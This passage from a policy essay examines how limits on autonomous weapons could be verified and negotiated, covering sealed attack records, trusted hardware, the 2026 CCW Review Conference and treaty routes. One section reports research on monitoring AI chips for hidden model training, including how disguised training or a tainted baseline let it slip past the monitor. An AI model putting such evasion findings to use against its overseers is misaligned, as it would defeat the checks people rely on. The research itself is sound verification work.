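Scharre and Lamberth also discuss rules on visible behaviour, such as how uncrewed warships should act when they come close to other ships. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of this kind for crewed ships in 1972. Limits on flight time or on attacks outside an assigned area are similar, since they also govern use. Checking such rules reveals very little that the inspected state could otherwise keep secret, because a rival can already track a drone's flight by radar. However, observed compliance is weak evidence of future compliance,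 since a software update can change the behaviour before the next encounter.

### Sealed records of each attack

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a six-step system for states to check attacks afterwards instead of inspecting software beforehand. It was meant for a treaty requiring a human to choose every target, so an army would need to prove that a human had.

1. When an operator selects a target and orders the attack, her control station saves the video and data she saw, a view of her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes that identify her and her commander.
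2. A device at the station computes a hash of this file. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from a file. If anyone alters a single bit of the file, the formula gives a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.
3. The device stores the hash together with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
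4. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which also logs the moment the weapon fires.
5. An international organisation periodically collects the hashes and times. The army keeps the files.
6. If someone disputes an attack, the organisation asks for the file, computes the hash again and compares the two.

Suppose the operator approves a target at 14:03:07 and the drone fires a missile at 14:03:15. If the hashes match a year later, the army has not altered the file since sealing it, and the times show that the approval came before the shot. The copy on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that station.

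In Altmann's 2024 version, the organisation would wait until the files were no longer useful to an enemy, probably not much longer than a year, and would then pick attacks to check, either at random or because something looked suspicious. Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. That is plausible for a large reusable drone but less so for one that costs a few hundred dollars.

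Rivals would learn very little from the stored hashes, but the times would show when each army attacked and how often. Gubrud and Altmann's claim that a thief who broke into the database would find only "strings of gibberish" is therefore slightly too optimistic.

Sealed records also make random sampling worthwhile, because an army cannot change a file after handing over its hash, whereas it can change a drone's software after an inspection. If 5% of an army's records showed an operator approving targets faster than anyone could look at them, a random sample of fifty would very probably include at least one such record. The records could therefore expose careless approval that a simple log of key presses would not show.

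These sealed records are much weaker against deliberate cheating. A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the army sealed it, but the file could have been false from the start. Gubrud and Altmann also admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An army could also carry out illegal attacks with unregistered drones. Investigators would then find a wreck with no glass box and have to establish whose drone it was before they could accuse anyone.

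Drones that explode on their targets also destroy the glass box on board. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its information to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. This removes the independent check on board the drone, and it fails if the enemy jams the link. The scheme is therefore weakest for the cheap attack drones that armies now use in the largest numbers.

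A genuine record may also fail to show the cause of a disaster. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation that identified old data in Maven, an American targeting system, as the likely cause. The data still classified the school as a military site. A Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon, and a sealed record of such an attack would presumably show a person approving the target. It would help investigators only if it also showed the source of the information on that person's screen.

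The Geneva text would allow some attacks that nobody approves individually. To check these, investigators would need the order that set the area, the duration and the type of target. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something close to this. Before launch, the army would load the limits of the mission into the weapon as machine-readable rules. While out of contact, the weapon would lose its authority to attack once it reached those limits. When it reconnected, it would return a record linking each decision to the rules then in force. Some kinds of attack would require separate approvals from several officers. The records would go to the army's own command system, so outsiders would still need the hashes. A munition that explodes on its target would return no record, because it never reconnects.

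In September 2026 Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the provision requiring that autonomous weapons be traceable. That provision would have been the natural basis for such records, but it was dropped in the closed session.

No state has adopted the sealed-record scheme. Its components exist, but Altmann says researchers still have to build and test the whole system and study systematically how an army might cheat it. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann nevertheless expect that records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together be enough to deter states from cheating. Their 2013 paper limits this expectation to weapons designed to attack people and "nonstrategic military targets", and says larger threats may need stronger measures. The war in Ukraine makes this distinction look less reassuring, because small drones that attack soldiers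 and vehicles have become some of the most important weapons on both sides.

### Software in a protected setting

Scharre and Lamberth briefly mention that inspectors might one day confirm how a program behaves without reading it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a protocol for a commercial version of this problem, in which a customer pays a company to train or run a model whose contents the company keeps secret. The company divides its computation into blocks and records hashes of the results. The customer then repeats selected blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip, and compares the results with the record, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.

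For the two-mode drone, a similar protocol might show that its computer had run the program the army declared. It would show that the program waits for a human decision only if someone had examined the program first. Examining the recognition model would prove little. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts would universally accept.

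Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose using hardware to address the problem of later updates. They would fit AI chips with a second processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that can provide verifiable reports of what the chip is doing. States could use it to prove that their drones require a human decision. If the processor only reports, a state could stop reporting at any time, though its rivals would notice and could do the same. If it also enforces the rules, it would block the forbidden mode.

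Rivals would have to trust the processor, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that two opposing blocs each supply one, and that the device lock itself whenever the two processors give different results. They also suggest that inspectors take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had included 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

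They call the application to weapons "quite speculative". Their open questions include how to stop an army from replacing the processor with an unrestricted chip once a war starts, and how rivals could check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. Replacement is the harder problem for small drones, since the computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreck was an ordinary product that anyone can buy. If the hardware worked, it could support a ban on owning drones with an automatic mode, and the enforcing version would also prevent their use.

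### Monitoring the chips that train models

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check what a state does with its AI chips:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
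- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

It covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It predicts that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, while the methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reviews two earlier studies of software that tries to recognise when a chip is training a model. The first used the electric current a chip draws and identified training with 97% accuracy on families of models that were new to the software. The second used the chip's own activity reports and reached 98% across nine types of chip. When the operator disguised the training in a way the software had not learned, detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first study, though a further test restored it to at least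 98%, and to 43% in the second.

Kimpson's own monitor is trained only on permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The experiment used one Nvidia H200 chip, a small language model and 23.4 hours of recorded current. On the test day the chip repeatedly switched between permitted work and hidden training, in bursts of five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

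The monitor depends on a recording of only permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training entirely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat it, as a government presumably would.

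*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all traffic in and out of a data centre at the point where it connects to the outside world. The device would make it harder to get the results of a secret computation out unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the computation. Someone would still have to search the building for hidden transmitters.

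A current sensor reveals when a chip is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing, but not the contents of a model, so states might accept it. However, a drone's recognition model is probably smaller than Kimpson's test model, which ran on a single chip. Detecting its training would require a sensor on nearly every powerful graphics card in the world, and Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain available even under their own, much more ambitious system. Once somebody has trained the model, anyone can copy it onto any number of drones. Chip monitoring could therefore support a limit on very large military models, but not one on small autonomous weapons.

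### Wreckage, witnesses and intelligence

Investigators already examine wrecked weapons, and they can do so without the accused army's cooperation. Kallenborn points to organisations such as Conflict Armament Research, which identifies the components of captured weapons and traces where they came from. A recovered drone may also hold flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Investigators can compare these with the army's doctrine, its training and any orders that a foreign intelligence service has intercepted.

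People may be the best source of evidence on whether a rule on use is being followed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. A few programmers can write an automatic mode in secret, but an army that uses it routinely needs hundreds or thousands of operators who know that they are not choosing the targets. Some of them will desert or be captured, and others will post videos. Altmann proposes that investigators question witnesses and search the internet for signs of cheating.

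With this kind of evidence, the accusing government has to reveal its own secrets. If it has intercepted an order to switch on the automatic mode, it may keep quiet, because publishing the order would reveal that it can listen in. Most of the evidence also comes from one side of a war, so other states have reason to doubt it. An independent body would help, even without official powers. Gubrud and Altmann regard the campaigner-run Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor as in effect the verification mechanism for the ban on anti-personnel mines.

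These methods can also reinforce one another. If a wreck raises suspicion, the organisation holding the sealed records can ask for the file. The army may refuse, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and that inspectors can presume the refusal hides something worse.

### Whether an unverified agreement is worth having

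A treaty concluded in the next few years would have to rely mostly on declarations, wreckage and intelligence. Some writers think it would still be worth having. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the CCW and the 2002 US-Russian treaty on nuclear warheads all lacked formal verification. They also argue that an agreement can reduce harm to civilians and soldiers even if some states break it.

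Others expect a treaty to change what governments want. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not join, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons openly. Wan and colleagues still credit the convention with making the use of cluster munitions harm a state's reputation, which it did not do before. Project Ploughshares goes further and suggests that negotiating a humanitarian restriction can lower the strategic value governments see in a weapon. Gubrud and Altmann would begin with a simple commitment not to develop, test, produce or use fully autonomous weapons. This would give states more time, and they could add detailed limits later.

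Altmann replies that an unverified ban can collapse even if every party joined it intending to comply. A party that secretly keeps a banned weapon could defeat one that gave the weapon up, and governments that intended to comply will foresee this and keep some of the weapons too. The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union ran a large secret germ weapons programme after joining, which the Russian government admitted in 1992. Wan and colleagues recall that major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001.

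There is also a political obstacle in the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, and verification was a major issue in the debate. The National Academies later published two reports on the technical issues, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. An official American commission on AI has called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". According to Altmann, governments have sometimes used complaints about verification as a pretext when they did not want to argue against arms control openly.

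Whether an unverified rule is worth having probably depends on how much an honest army loses when its enemy cheats. If an enemy ignores a rule that every munition must disarm on leaving its assigned area, the honest army is hardly worse off, so states could accept that rule on trust. Cheating on a ban on the automatic mode would put the honest army at a greater disadvantage, because in heavy jamming the cheater's drones would keep finding targets while the honest army's drones lost contact with their pilots. States would be unlikely to keep such a ban for long without better evidence of compliance than they can get today.

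### Matching methods to rules

Methods already in use can check limits on holding weapons with certain visible features, and rules on visible behaviour. Methods that could show whether a person approved an attack are still proposals.

| Method | Status | For a holdings limit | For a rule on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of types and numbers | In use for tanks and other heavy weapons | Gives inspectors a list to sample from | Little help |
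| Exchange of legal reviews | Proposal | Little help | Gives a standard for judging later attacks |
| Limits on size, payload or range | In use for missiles | Strong, but would also cover piloted drones | None |
| Rules on visible behaviour | In use for crewed ships | None | Good for flight time and area, but not for who chose the target |
| Sealed records of attacks | Proposal using existing components | None | Good for finding careless approval, weak against unregistered or exploding drones |
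| Software checks in a protected setting | Protocol for commercial AI, proposal for weapons | Could show which program a drone was running during a test | Useful only if hardware blocks later changes |
| Monitoring of AI chips | Prototype, tested on single chips | Very large models only | None |
| Wreckage, witnesses and intelligence | In use | Can expose undeclared weapons | The best evidence available now, but incomplete and often one-sided |

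## Which states must agree, and by what procedure

An army suffers as much from an enemy that never signed a rule as from one that signed it and cheats. Some states' absence therefore matters far more than others', and a procedure must be judged partly by which states it lets stay out. At The Hague, a large majority could write a weapons ban without the objectors, whereas in the CCW any one of the 128 parties can block one.

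### Voting and signing at The Hague

In 1899, a proposal went through a subcommission, a commission and the full conference, and each state had one vote at every stage. The Final Act listed the texts the conference had agreed on and gave governments until the end of the year to sign whichever they wanted. A state that had not signed a declaration could join it later by writing to the Dutch government, and a party could leave one with a year's notice.

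A vote at the conferences decided only whether governments would have a text to sign. Britain and the United States voted against the ban on expanding bullets and then did not sign it. The conventions worked the same way, and Baker notes that China and Switzerland declined to sign the one on land war.

In practice, a bare majority was not enough. The freeze on rifles and the ban on automatic rifles won narrow majorities, and neither became a declaration. The ban on expanding bullets had only two opponents, and even the 1907 renewal of the balloon ban had the support of about two-thirds of the delegations. Nobody wrote down a threshold, but the delegates seem to have been willing to proceed when a handful of delegations objected, and not when nearly half did.

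The conferences also postponed questions they could not settle. The 1899 conference asked a later one to take up the rights of neutrals and the naval bombardment of towns, and the 1907 conference produced conventions on both. In 1907 the small states rejected a plan for a permanent court on which the great powers would always have a judge and the other states would take turns. The conference removed the part on choosing judges and attached the rest of the draft to a voeu (a nonbinding recommendation).

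Britain's absence from the declarations on gas and bullets did little harm, because it lasted only eight years and Britain fought no European great power in that time. Because the United States had not joined either declaration, both lost their legal force when it entered the war in 1917, though armies had begun using gas long before then. The United States still interprets the rule on bullets in its own way. Absences weakened the 1907 balloon declaration much more, because it bound neither France nor Germany, the two powers most likely to fight each other. Both were bound by the bans on gas and bullets.

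Baker sees the non-binding resolutions of 1899, which delegates let pass in silence, as one origin of the consensus procedure that now dominates diplomacy. Every decision under the CCW, including the adoption of a binding protocol, requires consensus.

The CCW already resembles The Hague in letting states choose which agreements to accept. A state joins the CCW by accepting at least two of its protocols and may refuse the rest, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it. The veto applies earlier, when the parties decide whether to adopt the protocol. Russia can therefore prevent Ireland and Brazil from making a CCW rule for themselves, even though Russia would not have to accept it.

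### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. In December 2021 they could not agree to start negotiations because Russia and the United States were opposed, and according to Amnesty International UK, campaigners concluded that they might need a separate process. In 2023 governments told the expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 countries took this view a year later.

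On 14 October 2026, the seven states leading the push for a treaty, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, submitted a plan for the Seventh Review Conference. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that the plan called for 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. It listed no prohibitions, leaving negotiators to decide the content, starting from the expert group's September report.

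Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the conference opened on Monday 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, summarises reports by Politico and NPR that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other states got around its veto by meeting informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

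By the middle of the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states at that point (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a weaker commitment. If all of them are CCW parties, they make up just over three-quarters of the membership, a larger share than voted for the balloon declaration in 1907. The campaign's director put the number of open opponents at about a dozen worldwide (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

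The states that opposed binding rules are heavily armed. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted such rules along with the United States. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Russia and the United States took most of the blame afterwards, and some of the other governments may have been content with that.

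The fullest account of how the mandate changed comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty and is impatient with the CCW.

| Time | What the text asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
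| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday, 21 November | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
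| 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Diplomats were apparently unsure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Russia repeatedly took the floor on Friday with objections and small amendments, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. To avoid that, Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland softened their positions in the last hours, and the negotiators announced a deal at 4:30.

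The serious loss in Geneva was the change from a "legally binding protocol" to an "instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a code of good practice. Most reports concentrated on the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", but that probably matters less. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty.

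The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, because the group now has to write an instrument and not only elements of one. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. That is the two-tier approach, although the wording for it had been dropped from the mandate an hour before the deal. Switzerland called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted it.

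The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide between them by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each refuse again. A protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would enter into force six months after twenty states had accepted it, in the middle of 2029 at the earliest. Armies will not wait for a protocol, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

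Campaigners called for a process outside the CCW before the conference ended. No government appears to have announced one in the days that followed.

### Treaties among willing states

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon. In May 1996 the parties strengthened its protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Supporters drafted the text over the following year and finished it at a conference in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but withdrew its proposals when it could not get enough support. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, which later had more than 160 parties.

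Cluster munitions followed the same course ten years later. The CCW's 2006 Review Conference would not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008. Wan and colleagues list four differences between this Oslo Process and the CCW: states accepted the goal before they negotiated, they had a two-year deadline, they could vote, and civil society groups took part alongside governments. Because governments had to accept the goal to take part fully, none of the full participants was trying to stop a ban.

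Wan and colleagues recommend the same method for autonomous weapons. They concede that the treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but expect its standards to spread.

The two mine agreements give the fairest comparison of the procedures, because states wrote them within two years of each other about the same weapon. The CCW's amended mines protocol, adopted by consensus, sets numerical standards for self-destruction and requires states to mark minefields. The Ottawa Convention, negotiated under a voting rule, bans antipersonnel mines completely. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which hold the largest stocks, have all joined the protocol but not the convention. Neither agreement prevented the other, so supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could start their own negotiations and still take part in the expert group until 2028.

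The veto can also work against the powers that oppose a ban. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were willing to accept a CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions and allowed others. Members of the Oslo convention blocked it because they thought it would license the continued use of a weapon they had banned. If some states adopt a strong treaty on autonomous weapons, they could likewise block a weak CCW instrument in 2028, even if it were the only one the main military powers were likely to join.

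### Whether a norm reaches states outside the treaty

Some evidence suggests that a weapons treaty can influence states that have not joined it. Britain returned to ordinary bullets for the Boer War before it had joined the 1899 declaration against expanding bullets. The United States has not signed the convention on cluster munitions, but Textron, its last manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because the political climate made it difficult to get foreign sales approved.

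Russia has used cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine had joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans the mines. Wan and colleagues attribute reputational harm to the cluster munitions convention but do not measure it, and it did not stop Russia from using cluster munitions or the United States from supplying them.

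The norm has also weakened among states that had joined. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. It wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools", as Duerr recounts. The three Baltic states, Poland and Finland then left the Ottawa Convention, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which had never joined that convention.

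The loss of five states out of more than 160 is more serious than it sounds. Most of the other members do not expect an invasion, so they lose nothing by giving up mines. The five that left are among the few that the treaty put at a military disadvantage, so their decisions are a better test of it than the total number of members. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, so the threat alone did not determine whether a state left.

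These states followed the convention's rules for withdrawal by giving six months' notice and explaining their reasons in public. Under the same rules, the withdrawal of a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and in 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention, a step the text does not provide for.

Members of an Oslo-style treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have to choose between the treaty and their defence sooner than members of the Ottawa Convention did, after two decades of relative calm in Europe. Russia and Ukraine are already fighting with drones that can attack despite jamming, so Poland or Finland would be deciding whether to give up such weapons when they look most useful. These governments might accept a ban on weapons that hunt individual people, but they would be much less likely to give up a drone that finds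 tanks by itself.

Concern for reputation also restrains states most when people can recognise the weapon. People can identify an unexploded cluster bomblet from a photograph, and often the country that made it. A government can admit to using a drone but deny that the drone chose its target, as the arguments over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed.

### Negotiation through the General Assembly

All 193 UN members have one vote each in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. At least 65 of them are outside the CCW, including Iran, which exports attack drones. The Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding, but it can adopt the text of a treaty or call a conference to write one, and the treaty then binds the states that ratify it. This process is much closer to the procedure of 1899 than any used in Geneva.

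The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, shows how the UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty after a few states have blocked consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting it by consensus. Within a week its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. A state's vote on a treaty therefore does not settle whether it will join.

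The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the less encouraging case. The General Assembly called a conference, which adopted the text in 2017 with 122 votes. No state with nuclear weapons took part or has joined since, and few of the treaty's members ever had such weapons.

Large majorities in the Assembly have voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution received 164 votes in favour, the same number as an earlier one that Austria tabled with 43 co-sponsors, according to the ICRC. These votes overstate support for a treaty, since even India, which wants to keep the subject in the CCW, backed the 2025 text in committee. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Assembly as more flexible than the CCW and as a place for "moral and political pressure", a more modest role than negotiating.

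| Route | How states adopt a text | Main powers outside | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declarations, 1899 | Majority vote, in practice a large one | Britain until 1907, United States | One year's notice |
| CCW protocol | Consensus | None can be outvoted, though any may decline to join | One year's notice, delayed by war |
| Ottawa and Oslo conventions | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | Six months' notice, delayed by war |
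| General Assembly | Vote in the Assembly or in a conference it calls | Depends on the treaty; for the nuclear ban, every nuclear power | Set by each treaty |

Supporters have a reason to prefer the Assembly to an Oslo-style process, because opponents find it harder to dismiss a conference open to every UN member as a group of like-minded states. But supporters also risk a weaker text, because opposing governments can attend and propose amendments, and each has the same vote as a government that wants a strong text.

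### A menu of separate declarations

Another option, used at The Hague, is to divide the subject into several short agreements and let each government choose which to join. Germany, France and Russia accepted the bans on gas and expanding bullets but not the balloon ban of 1907, while the United States accepted the balloon ban but not the other two. If the conferences had put all three bans in one treaty, each of these governments would have had a reason to reject it.

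The rules for autonomous weapons could likewise be divided into separate declarations. One could require munitions to disarm when they leave their assigned area, another could limit how long weapons may fly over towns without a communications link, and a third could ban autonomous weapons that target people.

Russia might refuse even the rule on stray munitions, but that refusal would be harder to defend than its refusal of a whole treaty, because it would have to explain why its munitions should stay armed after they strayed. Neither that rule nor the limit on flight time contains the single standard of human control that the United States opposes. The ban on targeting people would mostly attract the states that already want a treaty.

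The best argument for separate agreements that states can join individually is that, under a single mandate, some disputes in Geneva about part of the subject hold up all of it. Governments spent the last night of the Review Conference arguing about whether an instrument would contain any prohibitions at all. They might have found it easier to vote on a specific prohibition.

A short term would make it easier for a cautious government to sign. Captain Crozier argued in 1899 that nobody could yet know what the airship would be good for, and his argument applies at least as well to software. But how a term ends matters more than how long it is. The first balloon ban expired automatically, so its supporters had to win a new vote just as airships were becoming useful. The mine convention continued after its term unless a state left it, so a government that wanted to be free of the rule had to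 withdraw publicly. The second design is clearly better for autonomous weapons, with a conference every few years to change the figures.

A notice period would protect rivals less than it does with other weapons. When Poland leaves a ban on mines, it has to make or buy them. Unless the declaration also prohibited development, a state leaving a ban on an automatic mode could have the software ready on the day the notice expired, so its rivals would be warned but would gain hardly any time beyond the notice period.

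Opponents of a menu of separate declarations can argue that governments will sign only those that don't constrain them. The main military powers would accept the rule on stray munitions, refuse the ban on targeting people, and cite their signature when criticized. Their refusal might also weaken the legal case for the ban. Supporters can now argue that the Martens Clause and existing duties already forbid machines to target individual people, and no state has had to contradict them formally. If the United States, Russia and Israel declined to sign a declaration containing the ban, their lawyers could cite the refusal as evidence that customary law contains no such rule.

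Dividing the subject would also prevent a possible bargain. Under the two-tier approach, armies would give up a few kinds of autonomous weapon and keep broad freedom to use the rest. If a state has that freedom without signing anything, supporters of a treaty have nothing left to offer in return for the bans. The limits also depend on one another. For example, a maximum flight time protects few people if the munition may attack any vehicle it finds.

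The objection about the bargain is weaker than it was a few years ago, since Russia would not even agree in November to negotiate one. The legal objection, that a refusal to sign might affect existing law, is stronger. Supporters could reduce that risk by copying the Martens Clause into every declaration and adding a sentence that says refusing to sign has no such effect, though a court would not have to treat that sentence as decisive.

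A menu of separate declarations would therefore suit the narrow technical rules better than the ban on targeting people. A declaration on stray munitions would be useful with forty members and no great powers, because a government loses almost nothing by complying alone. A limit on flight time over towns is harder to keep alone, because jamming would stop the complying army's attacks in a city while its enemy's continued, so Russia's neighbours would want Russia to sign it first.

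The CCW could adopt declarations like these as separate protocols, but only by consensus, so any one state could block them. A group of states or the General Assembly could open them for signature without consensus. France's proposed "hybrid document" would borrow a different feature of The Hague, whose Final Acts recorded both binding agreements and non-binding wishes. In 1899 the delegates put armaments among the wishes. If the CCW adopted the French proposal, the provisions that Russia and the United States dislike most would probably end up in the non-binding part.
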